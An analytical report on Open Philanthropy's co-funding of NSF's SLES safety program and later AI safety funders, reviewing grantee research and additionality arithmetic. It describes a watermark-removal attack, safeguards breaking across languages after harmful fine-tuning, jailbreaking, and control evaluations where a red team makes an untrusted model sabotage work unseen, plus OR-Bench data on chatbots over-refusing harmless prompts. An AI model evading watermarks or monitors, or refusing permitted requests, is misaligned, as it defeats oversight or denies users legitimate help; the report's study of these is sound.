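The steering vector accounts for most of the improvement. When the researchers left it out and kept the rest of the first training stage, the TruthfulQA result fell to 52.2. A vector trained on TruthfulQA also scored 79.8 on TriviaQA, close to the 84.0 from training on TriviaQA itself, so the method can still work when the subject changes somewhat.

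This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that the method detects false answers better than its predecessors. A result of 84.2 means the detector ranks a true and a false answer in the wrong order about one time in six. The bank wanted to catch 95 percent of false answers, which would probably require rejecting many true ones. The small number of labels also slightly understates the total, since the researchers used another 100 question-and-answer pairs for validation.

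The way the researchers decided what was true is a harder problem for anyone worried about advanced AI. In the main tests, software compared each answer with a reference answer and counted it as true if the two were similar enough. That works for trivia but would not work for a system that proposed a new drug, because there would be no reference answer.

Even so, the paper fits the SLES call very well, because its method examines a model's internals and its safety gain doesn't come from better ordinary performance. The steering vector doesn't change the model's parameters, and an operator can remove it at any time, so the model becomes no more capable. The paper would probably pass even the stricter test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. The subject also suits Open Philanthropy, which already funded other academics' work on truthful AI.

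### Harvard's proof about watermarks

Harvard's team had promised theoretical assurances that generative AI would stay within its intended behavior. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which the team brought to the workshop, instead proved that one safeguard, "strong" watermarking, is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the text or image.

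The workshop slides by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2025), give two main assumptions: judging whether an output is good is easier than producing a good one, and there are many good outputs to choose from.

Suppose a student wants to remove the watermark from an AI-written essay. One program replaces a short passage, and another checks whether the essay is still as good. If it is, the student keeps the change. Otherwise, the student tries a different one. Repeating this produces a random walk through the space of good essays. If the walk can reach enough of that space, the result eventually no longer depends on the original essay and is close to a random good essay.

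A useful watermark detector can't flag many essays written without the AI, or it would accuse honest students. If it flags one in a thousand good essays, it will flag the student's final version about as rarely.

The researchers tested the attack on three watermarking schemes for language models and on schemes for images. It removed all the watermarks with only minor loss of quality. In the image tests, another AI model repainted the image one patch at a time. As it repainted more patches, the detector's evidence for the watermark fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance, while image quality stayed roughly the same.

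Limiting a model to questions with few possible answers, such as who is president, does not get around the proof. The attack fails on those questions because the answers cannot be varied, but that also leaves no room for a watermark. Weaker watermarks, which resist only certain kinds of change, are still possible and might catch people who make no effort to hide what they did. The result counts against relying on watermarks to stop determined misuse. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

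SLES probably paid for little of this. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) presented the finished result on 9 November 2023, within weeks of NSF's announcement of the first awards. A team could hardly have won the grant, proved the theorem, run the experiments and written the paper in that time. A talk at a grantees' meeting shows a team's interests, but not necessarily what the grant funded.

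### UCLA's proofs and refusal tests

The joint project of UCLA and the University of Illinois studied how to verify and enforce safety constraints in "AI-based sequential generation". The workshop program listed Cho-Jui Hsieh's talk under sequential generative models, but the title of his slides, *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs* (Hsieh, 2025), describes the work better. The slides present mathematical proofs with applications in control systems, and tests for language models.

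The proofs come from a tool called alpha-beta-CROWN, which tries to prove that a neural network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. For example, suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and has two units. One outputs *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the safety limit for the total is 1.5.

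Each unit can output at most 1, so a simple calculation puts the total at no more than 2. That is above the limit, so the tool can't yet show that the network is safe. It then splits the range at zero. When *x* is negative, the unit for positive numbers always outputs zero, so the total is at most 1. The total is also at most 1 when *x* is positive, because the other unit outputs zero. The total is under the limit in both halves, so the network is safe for the whole range.

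Larger networks need many more splits, which can soon require too much computation. *Science of Safe AI* describes formal bounds as an attractive defense but one that is difficult to achieve in practice for language models. This is probably why the UCLA team's proofs were used in control engineering.

The tool won an international verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, so its success began before SLES existed. In the slides, Hsieh credits the NSF project with a specific extension, which lets the tool handle more general functions than the simple kind of network in the example.

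For language models, the team measured "over-refusal", in which a chatbot turns down a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Hsieh's example is a chatbot that refuses to tell a dark joke. Their test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but aren't, a harder subset of 1,000, and a set of toxic prompts for comparison. Among the models they tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a correlation of 0.878 (the maximum is 1). Hsieh concludes that most models "simply trade over-refusal for safety".

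Suppose one chatbot refuses 95 percent of toxic prompts and 40 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 70 percent and 10 percent. A test with only toxic prompts would rank the first chatbot as much safer, though it may just be more likely to refuse any prompt. The correlation is a good reason to always test both kinds of prompt. It doesn't prove the trade-off is unavoidable, since a developer might still find a way to make a model refuse only the toxic prompts.

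This is useful, but it falls short of the project's summary, in which NSF said the team would "provide assurance" of how AI programs behave in mission-critical situations. A benchmark shows how a model responded to the prompts it contains, but it can't rule out a bad response to a different prompt.

### Illinois's work on editing models

Han Zhao and Tong Zhang's project at Illinois was supposed to produce automatic measures of whether a language model is consistent and truthful. In *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, Zhao (2025) instead presented methods for finding the parts of a model that hold a particular skill and copying them into another model. On the final slide, Zhao thanks the SLES program for its support.

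Developers often train a general model further on a single task, which slightly changes its internal numbers, or weights. To get one model that can do several tasks, they can average the changes from each task's training. Suppose a model has four weights. Training it to recognize angry reviews changes them by +0.6, 0, +0.1 and 0, and training it to spot bad grammar changes them by 0, −0.4, −0.1 and 0. The average is +0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0, so the merged model gets only half of each important change.

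In Localize-and-Stitch, Zhao and his colleagues first look for the few changes that matter to each task, then copy them into the merged model at full strength. In this example, they would copy the +0.6 for reviews and the −0.4 for grammar. They tested the method on 12 language tasks with a small model, RoBERTa-base, keeping about 1 to 10 percent of the weights.

The work most closely linked to safety applies the same idea to a model's safeguards. If someone trains a multilingual model on harmful examples in one language, its safeguards can fail in other languages too. Zhao attributes this to the languages sharing the weights responsible for safe behavior. To support this, the researchers copied the altered weights into a normal model, and its safeguards failed even in languages the attack hadn't used. A developer who repairs or tests a model only in English therefore can't assume much about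 its safety in Hindi or Italian.

The model-merging work fits the call less well. One of its main aims is better performance across several tasks, which is close to the ordinary progress NSF excluded. Zhao also lists transparency as a benefit, but with a question mark after it.

Adams reported the award in September 2024, only five months before the workshop, and the Localize-and-Stitch paper is also from 2024. Zhao may have presented what was ready, some of which the team probably started before it received the money. The measures of consistency and truthfulness could have come later, so it would be unfair to conclude that the team had abandoned its plan.

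### Whether the groups changed direction

Li and Zhu's (2025) slides on the Wisconsin project, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, show how a project on unfamiliar inputs could turn toward language models. They begin with a vision system for self-driving cars that labels an object unlike anything in its training data as a billboard, with 95 percent confidence, and so treats it as safe to keep driving. The next slides show mistakes that models taking both images and text make when their inputs change. The last of the project's three lines of research is "safety-aware learning for foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

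NSF's 2023 summary of the project does not mention foundation models, but it is only one sentence long, and the full proposal may have included them. Hallucination is also a slightly different problem from unfamiliar input, because a model can give a false answer to an ordinary question. So the Wisconsin group had at least moved beyond NSF's public description of the project.

Few other teams seem to have made the same change. First-round researchers whose projects were not about generative AI gave ten of the short talks at the workshop, and none of the ten titles mentions language models. Titles can hide a change, as Wisconsin's did, but most of these name the same sort of work as the original summaries, such as stress tests for self-driving cars and backup controllers for autonomous systems. In the second round, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis were still working on monitoring and safe learning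 for control systems.

Some of the Penn researchers combined language models with robots. Osbert Bastani of the SpecsRL team presented a poster on using specifications and language models to design rewards, the scores a system learns from. That work uses the language model as a tool, and making the model safe is not the main aim.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), from George Pappas's group at Penn, describes RoboGuard, a safety system for robots that get their plans from a language model. The robot's designer writes safety rules in ordinary language before the robot starts work. One part of RoboGuard works out what those rules mean in the robot's current surroundings. For example, a rule against blocking exits might become an instruction to stay a meter away from a particular door. Another part then produces a plan that obeys the rules.

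RoboGuard is a good example of what defenders of the SLES portfolio hoped for, because it uses methods from control engineering to restrain a language model. But it deals with the physical actions of robots, so its methods would need adapting for an agent that only moves money or writes software. Pappas's part in both projects doesn't show that SLES paid for RoboGuard.

Huan Zhang, the Illinois leader of the UCLA and Illinois project, presented a poster on verifying neural networks in "Control, Robotics, Graphics, and More", although the project was originally about generated sequences.

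Several teams also moved into security, which the call had excluded. The Harvard team attacked watermarks, the Illinois team attacked the safeguards of multilingual models, and Hsieh's slides list work on "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules). This looks like drift from the call, but it may serve Open Philanthropy's purpose better, because people can deliberately misuse a powerful language model. There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy asked for the change.

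SLES probably did not cause the Wisconsin group's turn to language models. If the program had been pushing its grantees in that direction, more of them would likely have moved. Other researchers had been looking for signs of truth and falsehood inside language models since at least 2023, according to the work that Park and colleagues cite. Li's group already specialized in detecting inputs that a model was not trained to handle, so detecting falsehood in language models was a natural next subject.

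SLES may still have made the move easier. Its call was broad enough for Li's group to change focus and stay within the subject of the grant, which a narrower call on self-driving cars would not have allowed. The program could therefore have helped the Wisconsin group change focus without affecting the robotics teams, whose laboratories and training gave them less reason to change.

### Why acknowledgments are weak evidence

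Comparing papers by the same group under different grants could help separate the program's effect from the field's. If Li's students turned to language models as quickly in papers funded only by the Air Force as in those funded by SLES, SLES probably made little difference. The case for its influence would be much stronger if the shift appeared only in papers funded by SLES.

Many papers credit several funders, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one of them. Park and colleagues thank the Air Force's research office, NSF, the Sloan Foundation and Schmidt Sciences without saying who paid for what. Each of the four could count the paper among its results, even though the work might have gone ahead without that funder's grant, because a professor with several grants can often pay a student from another one.

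The Wisconsin case is especially hard to interpret because Schmidt Sciences, also a private philanthropy, lists Li under a program called AI Safety Science in *Sharon Li*, a profile on its website. If private money did draw Li's group toward the safety of language models, it could as easily have been Schmidt's as Open Philanthropy's.

Acknowledgments can also leave a funder out. Park and colleagues credit two NSF awards by number in their paper but mention neither SLES nor Open Philanthropy. One of the awards, IIS-2331669, is probably the SLES grant. If so, they omitted the credit that NSF required them to give the private partners. Zhao thanks "the NSF SLES program" on the final slide but doesn't mention the partners, so a search for Open Philanthropy's name would miss both the paper and the slides.

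Dates and specific claims are more informative than general thank-yous. The Harvard result appeared too soon after the award for SLES to have paid for much of it, and alpha-beta-CROWN was winning competitions before the program began. Hsieh's statement that the NSF project extended the tool to more general functions is better evidence, because other researchers can compare the tool before and after the grant. But that comparison can't show whether the team would have made the extension with other funding.

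## How much influence a minority share of the money buys

Open Philanthropy's gift covered a quarter of the planned cost of SLES. A gift of that size can be worthwhile if it draws the agency's own money toward the co-funder's concern or changes which projects the agency picks. Simple arithmetic shows how large either effect must be.

### The gain from each dollar given

Let *T* be the program's total budget, *g* the gift, and *r* the share of *T* that goes to work fitting the co-funder's purpose. Let *b* be the relevant work, in dollars, that the agency would have funded anyway. The program then pays for *rT* of relevant work, and subtracting *b* leaves the gift's additionality, meaning the relevant research that happens only because of the co-funder's money. Per dollar given, that is

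gain = (*rT* − *b*) / *g*.

For SLES, *T* was $20 million and *g* was $5 million. The other two numbers are assumptions. If *r* is 0.3 and *b* is $2 million, the program pays for $6 million of relevant work, of which $4 million is additional. The gain is then 4/5, or 0.8, so each dollar from Open Philanthropy would have bought 80 cents' worth of additional research on the problem it cared about.

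A direct grant to a relevant project that nobody else would fund has a gain of 1. Co-funding matches that when *rT* − *b* = *g*, so it breaks even at *r* = (*g* + *b*)/*T* = 7/20 = 0.35. The table shows the gain under other assumptions.

| Relevant share (*r*) | *b* = $0 | *b* = $2 million | *b* = $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
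| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A negative gain means the agency would have funded more relevant work without the gift, perhaps because the new program took money from a better one.

The difference between an *r* of 0.3 and 0.35 is $1 million, about the size of one average first-round award. So if NSF had picked one more project on advanced AI in place of one on vehicles, the gift would have broken even. A say in selection would have been so valuable to Open Philanthropy because it would have applied to the whole $20 million, four times its gift. If the five relevant projects among the 21 known ones got average-sized awards, *r* was about 0.24 and the gain, with *b* still at $2 million, was about 0.55.

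The comparison slightly overstates the value of direct grants, because they aren't fully additional either. The Wisconsin group credited four funders in its paper on false answers. If a fifth of a direct grant replaces money the researcher would have found elsewhere, its gain is also 0.8. The formula leaves out the value of safer cars, which a co-funder might care about somewhat even if they weren't the reason for its gift.

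### Substitution

The hardest number to estimate is *b*, because an agency can use outside money to pay for what it would have funded anyway. Economists who study foreign aid know this problem well. For example, a donor might give a government $5 million for a clinic that the health ministry had already budgeted for. The ministry builds the clinic and spends the $5 million it saved on a road. The donor has in effect paid for the road, but wouldn't discover this by visiting the clinic.

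The same thing could happen at NSF even if no one misused any money. Here are four guesses about what the agency would have done without Open Philanthropy, all assuming that 30 percent of the actual program was relevant.

| What NSF would have done without the gift | *b* | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | $0 | 1.2 |
| A $15 million program with the same mix of projects | $4.5 million | 0.3 |
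| A $20 million program with the same mix | $6 million | 0 |
| A $20 million program with only a tenth of it relevant | $2 million | 0.8 |

If the gift simply makes a planned program bigger, the gain equals *r*, which is less than the gain from a fully additional direct grant unless every project is relevant. To do better, the co-funder has to either bring in agency money that would have gone elsewhere or improve the mix of projects.

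In the last row, the entire gain comes from improving the mix, which is what a check on drift is supposed to do. But *b* would also be $2 million if NSF had planned a program a third the size with the same mix, in which case the co-funder would not have influenced the mix. A good return on the gift is therefore not evidence that the co-funder kept the program to its purpose.

Donors try to prevent substitution by requiring the recipient to match the gift or to keep its own spending at the previous year's level. A match only helps if the agency wouldn't have spent the money that way anyway, even when the match looks as generous as NSF's planned $15 million. The spending rule doesn't help with a new program, which has no previous year's spending to maintain. The best evidence on *b* is the announcement on LessWrong, which called Open Philanthropy's support essential. Such acknowledgments tend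 to overstate the donor's role, but a year of negotiation also suggests that NSF didn't already have a finished program that only needed more money.

### The price of moving a scientist to a new topic

An agency that wants to raise *r* still has to find people who will do the work. Funders have long assumed that scientists will change direction for a targeted grant, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a blog post on research by the economist Kyle Myers. It was unclear whether scientists do, or how much it costs to persuade them.

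In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ask for work on a particular disease, method or population. He compared several hundred calls with scientists' publication histories to see how their decisions to apply depended on the money and on how far the topic was from their existing work. His model also accounts for competition, since a bigger award attracts more applicants and lowers everyone's odds.

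Suppose a hypothetical funding call offers $330,000 a year, and 10 percent of the scientists who already work on its topic apply, but only 2 percent of those whose work is one step away do. If the agency would have to offer $1.33 million a year to get 10 percent of the second group to apply, the price of that step is the difference, $1 million a year.

The published abstract of Myers's study describes the costs of redirecting scientists as large but gives no dollar figure. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference," would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists respond much more to funding calls close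 to their ongoing work.

Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, using groups of applications from the same year, funding institute and scientific field to judge what would otherwise have happened. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research came out about even. In the published version, he wrote that the extra cost of targeted grants "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue them.

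SLES paid much less than Myers's price. Its largest grants totaled $1.5 million, or $500,000 a year over three years, often divided among several professors. Moving from robot control to the inner workings of language models is also probably more than a small step. So it isn't surprising that most control engineers who won SLES grants proposed work in their own field.

A biomedical figure may not apply closely to computer science, because a biologist may need new animals and equipment to change subjects, while a computer scientist can sometimes do it with rented processors and a new graduate student. The Wisconsin group began studying false chatbot answers without any sign of a huge payment, though this was a small change for them.

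Myers's result implies that the scientists a co-funder can attract cheaply already work close to its topic. Some of them would have done the research anyway, which raises *b*. Scientists who are new to the topic are expensive to attract. A broad call avoids that expense by letting people apply without changing their research much, but this lowers *r*.

### The threat to leave

Once NSF had published the call, Open Philanthropy could no longer change the wording and had no vote on the awards. Its main source of power was then its ability to refuse further funding, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

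A co-funder's threat to stop giving is stronger when more gifts are still to come. Suppose a co-funder gives $2.5 million a round and wants an interpretability researcher on every panel. The agency's staff dislike outside interference and would forgo up to $4 million in future gifts to avoid it. With one round left, refusing would lose them $2.5 million, so they refuse. With three rounds left, it would lose them $7.5 million, so they will probably find a researcher. After the last payment, the co-funder has no future gifts to withhold.

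SLES was close to the worst case for a co-funder's influence. By the time NSF announced the first awards, only one round remained, and its deadline was about three months away. Open Philanthropy describes its contribution as a single grant of $5 million, but the payment schedule isn't public. If it paid the whole sum at the start, it had no control over even the second round's money, and its only leverage was the prospect of funding a third round, which never took place.

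NSF could also have doubted that a co-funder in this position would withdraw. Withdrawing after researchers had spent weeks on proposals would have hurt people whom Open Philanthropy wanted to bring into the field. NSF could have continued with $15 million and made slightly fewer awards, while the co-funder would no longer have seen the proposals.

Losing the co-funder's $5 million would matter more to some people at NSF than to others. It is about 0.6 percent of the nearly $800 million that the Federation of American Scientists estimates NSF spends on AI research, so the director's office would hardly notice. But for the four program officers named in the SLES call, it was a quarter of the program. Those officers also had the most influence over the awards, so the co-funder was more likely to be heard than its share of the agency's budget suggests. NSF also had to consider its reputation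 with other donors. It said in its *Updates on Priorities* (2025) that it was still seeking partnerships with philanthropic foundations.

### The end of SLES and the fate of the Harvard grant

NSF accepted no SLES proposals after January 2024 and has archived the program's page without giving a reason or naming a successor. The simplest explanation is that SLES finished on schedule, since NSF's call listed planned spending only for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Some people may have hoped it would continue. In *Science of Safe AI*, Alur and his colleagues described the two calls as "the first two iterations" and argued that safety needs government money because companies find it hard to profit from it.

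The program's ending is some evidence about *b*. NSF could have run a third round if it had wanted the program badly enough to pay for it alone, so the gift probably didn't replace much money that NSF had already set aside for the subject. That is good for additionality, but it also means the gift didn't create a lasting NSF program. Both inferences are weak because NSF's priorities and budget changed so much in 2025.

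Those changes probably reached Harvard's SLES grant, one of the program's few projects on generative AI. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, counted 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion on the agency's list of 21 May in *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that nearly 200 of these were part of a general termination of Harvard's grants. The SLES grant was probably among them, because it was less than two years old and would normally still have been running, though neither organization names it.

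It is also unclear whether the team got its money back. In September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the administration had unlawfully cut off Harvard's research funding. Sella, Arsenault and colleagues reported in *NSF Lifts Grant Hold on Harvard After Media Inquiries* that NSF had released some of the Harvard grants it was withholding, but the published summary does not identify this one.

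Losing the Harvard project could have deprived Open Philanthropy of much of what it paid for. If the project was worth the maximum $1.5 million and lost all of it, *rT* in the example would fall from $6 million to $4.5 million and the gain from 0.8 to 0.5. The actual loss would be smaller, because the team had already spent some of the money.

Such a termination wouldn't be agenda drift, since NSF ended Harvard's grants for reasons unrelated to AI safety, but a co-funder that cares about results has to worry about it just as much. NSF does not consider appeals against terminations of this kind. It also waives the annual and final reports on terminated projects, and those reports were the only information about results it had promised its SLES partners.

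### Open Philanthropy's own call

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a call for proposals without a government partner. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, twice SLES's planned budget, and had more available if the applications were good enough. *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 research areas and gives two motives: keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control, and finding methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

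| | SLES | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any learning-enabled system, including vehicles and medical software | Mostly language models and agents built from them |
| Skillful pursuit of the wrong goal | One example in the introduction | A condition of eligibility in one of the favorite areas |
| Attackers | Out of scope | Part of several areas |
| Looking inside models | Invited "in some instances" | Seven of the 21 areas |
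| First step for applicants | A full proposal with four required sections | A 300-word expression of interest |
| Size of grants | Up to $1.5 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| Target for a decision | Six months | About two months |

The difference is clearest in the treatment of unintended goals. NSF had mentioned them but required nothing about them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide to the 2025 call, lists the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave among its favorite areas. To be eligible in that area, a project has to look for cases where the model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. Hallucinations and honest mistakes don't count, because Open Philanthropy expects developers to fix them as models become more capable. The Wisconsin detector for false answers would therefore not have qualified, though it might have fit the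 area on monitoring a model's internal activity.

Another favorite area, "control evaluations," resembles the Illinois backup controller for cars and drones. In both, engineers get useful work from a system they don't fully trust while something else watches for trouble. The Illinois engineers didn't have to assume deliberate sabotage, but a control evaluation has a red team that tries to make the untrusted model sabotage the work without getting caught. The blue team has to finish the work anyway or catch the sabotage.

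The two calls do overlap. Open Philanthropy wanted principled theories of AI behavior, like the theories engineers have for nuclear plants and rockets, which is close to NSF's request for rigorous evidence. It also wanted ways to estimate the probability of bad behavior too rare to find by sampling, which is similar to what the CRASH team does with traffic, but for language models. A control theorist could have applied to Open Philanthropy, but would have had to write about language models.

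By Open Philanthropy's own standards, *r* was presumably close to 1 in its call. But the 2025 list doesn't show what Open Philanthropy wanted from NSF in 2022, because several of the experiments it cites hadn't been done then and language models became much more capable in the meantime.

### The move to direct grants

The call was part of a rapid expansion. Coefficient Giving, as the organization is now called, reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The whole SLES gift would have been about 3 percent of the 2025 total.

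Coefficient Giving's funding has grown even faster since. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a broader category that includes security and efforts to bring people into the field. Funding in that category was $351 million in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

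That grant is eight times the planned budget of SLES. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, compared with a year for the negotiations with NSF. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only initial funder, so it has far more leverage than it had over SLES. It promised $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Those conditions don't concern the direction of the research, but they give the funder a natural opportunity to ask about progress.

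Coefficient Giving has not announced a departure from government co-funding. It doesn't mention the subject in its account of the expansion, and a donor that doesn't renew a one-time gift may still be open to making another. Other outside backers have kept joining a British government fund, which had reached £27 million by the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But Coefficient Giving has grown by making more grants that it controls, and a gift the size of the one to NSF would now be a very small part of its work.

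Staff time could change the calculation. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff limits its impact more than anything else. Its staff had to investigate the grants they made under the 2025 call, whereas NSF organized the review of every SLES proposal. A funder with plenty of money and too few people might accept a gain of 0.8 per dollar if the agency did most of the review work. It would need a standard agreement, though, because a year of negotiation would use up much of the staff time that NSF's review saves.

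### What a government program can still offer

The best remaining argument for co-funding is that an agency can reach researchers who would never apply to Open Philanthropy. Most SLES grantees came from control theory and neighboring fields, and they already knew how to apply to NSF. But Open Philanthropy also tried to recruit newcomers in 2025, encouraging even people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, and it funds ordinary university professors. The University of Maryland's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior* describes a $1 million grant to a computer scientist, about as much as an average SLES project received. The agency is therefore probably better only at reaching people who don't follow AI safety at all, and Myers's results suggest that these people are also the hardest to draw into the field.

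A federal grant also carries prestige at universities that private money lacks. A department that regards AI risk as a fringe subject may reconsider when NSF funds it. In NSF's announcement of the first SLES awards, its director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that the commitment "sends a clear message to the AI research community." This effect is hard to value, and the formula leaves it out. If $5 million made the subject respectable in 20 engineering departments, the money may have been well spent whatever the value of *r*.

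Continuity was once the easiest advantage of government funding to defend, but is now much harder to defend. Agencies can support a field for decades while foundations change their minds, but SLES lasted for two rounds, and NSF grant terminations continued after 2025. *New NSF terminations* (2026), by Grant Witness, a project that tracks disrupted grants, found 19 new ones in April and May 2026 and noted that NSF hadn't updated its public list since June 2025. A private funder that depends largely on one couple's fortune has its own risks, but for now it is the one expanding.

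### AI Forge

NSF has meanwhile worked with DARPA to develop AI Forge, a program on closely related subjects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with AI companies, collaborated on it. AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend). Its stated purpose is national security, and NSF doesn't describe it as a successor to SLES.

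Some of the research challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) are closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than most of the SLES portfolio is. *AI Forge* asks for models that recognize the limits of their competence and seek human help when the stakes are high. It also discusses AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training, and asks for ways to contain an agent on the assumption that it "may not be inherently trustworthy."

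The official pages name no philanthropic funder. Eight leading AI companies still helped to set the agenda, joining officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies at a January 2026 workshop that reached consensus on the challenges. NSF's *AI Forge* says that a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will "identify, fund, and manage" the research, which leaves room for company money, but it lists no contributions. The companies apparently influenced the subject of the program without first paying a quarter of its cost. The government wants their models and expertise, and a philanthropy has less of either to offer.

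AI Forge's terms are quite different from those of SLES. GovSignals, which runs the program's website, says in *About AI Forge* that a Governing Council picks winners after applicants pitch their ideas in person or online. Awards last 12 months and are capped at $1.5 million in the first cycle, and new calls should follow about every six months. The site lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet.

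A team with the maximum award would have $1.5 million for one year, which is more than Myers's rough estimate of what a small change of direction costs. It is unclear whether anyone would stay with the new subject after the 12 months.

AI Forge also changes the calculation for any future co-funder. If the government already pays for interpretability and control, *b* is larger than it was in 2022, and a gift needs a higher *r* to break even. A co-funder would have a new chance to leave every six months, so its threat to leave would be stronger than it was in SLES. But DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges just as often, and the program could drift with each revision.

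## Britain's Alignment Project, a fund with many outside backers

In July 2025 the British government opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. NSF had mentioned this problem only in the introduction to its SLES call. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the government's science department, runs the fund with 15 other backers, including several companies that build AI systems.

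The fund began with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, and UK AISI had announced the first 60 awards, to projects in eight countries (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

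### Who pays

| Kind of backer | Names | Published contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in Britain; the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); Australia's AI Safety Institute | CIFAR, $1 million |
| Philanthropies | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | None |
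| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, £5.6 million; Amazon, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

CIFAR is a charity, but it runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, so the table puts it with the public bodies. When it joined the coalition, Schmidt Sciences (2025) reported the coalition's total, up to $20 million, but not its own share. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the £12 million that arrived in February 2026. Its contribution was about a fifth of the whole fund, not far below Open Philanthropy's quarter of SLES.

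Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not on the list. Even at its starting size, the British fund was large compared with that organization's closest equivalent. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year at about $12 million. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, used a narrower category than Coefficient Giving does in counting $46 million for 2024.

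UK AISI planned a second round for the summer of 2026 but did not open one. On the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI tells applicants that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" and expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist at the launch, has since left to run Resolution, the nonprofit that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million, but no public evidence connects his departure to the lack of a second round. Like Open Philanthropy after SLES, the fund's backers have seen what one call produced and, for now, have no second call to improve.

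### Who wrote the agenda and who chose the projects

UK AISI's alignment and control teams drew up the research agenda with outside collaborators. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the LessWrong post that introduced the agenda, they wrote that they chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrate. The whole agenda falls under two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

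The agenda turns these into questions for particular disciplines, so an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the relevant part. Many of the alignment questions reflect the teams' own interest in debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a less capable judge can tell which is right. UK AISI acknowledged that the detail reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, and asked readers not to take it as a ranking.

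UK AISI also appointed seven expert advisers to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. One is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the awards. UK AISI had promised applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and under its rules the advisers have no role in choosing individual projects.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, describes the selection in more detail:

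1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget.
2. UK AISI researchers, called research sponsors, judged the eligible ones for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. A proposal had to pass on all five.
3. Each shortlisted team spent several weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor.
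4. A panel without those sponsors reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations. UK AISI kept the sponsors off it to avoid "advocacy bias".
5. A selection board made the final decisions. UK AISI didn't name the board's members in its rules or explain whether backers had seats on it.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Specialists on UK AISI's staff turned away about seven in eight, shortlisting 101, and helped to rewrite the shortlisted proposals. The independent panel and board then funded 60 of these, turning away only about two in five. Under NSF's rules, a panel of outside academics would have read all the applications.

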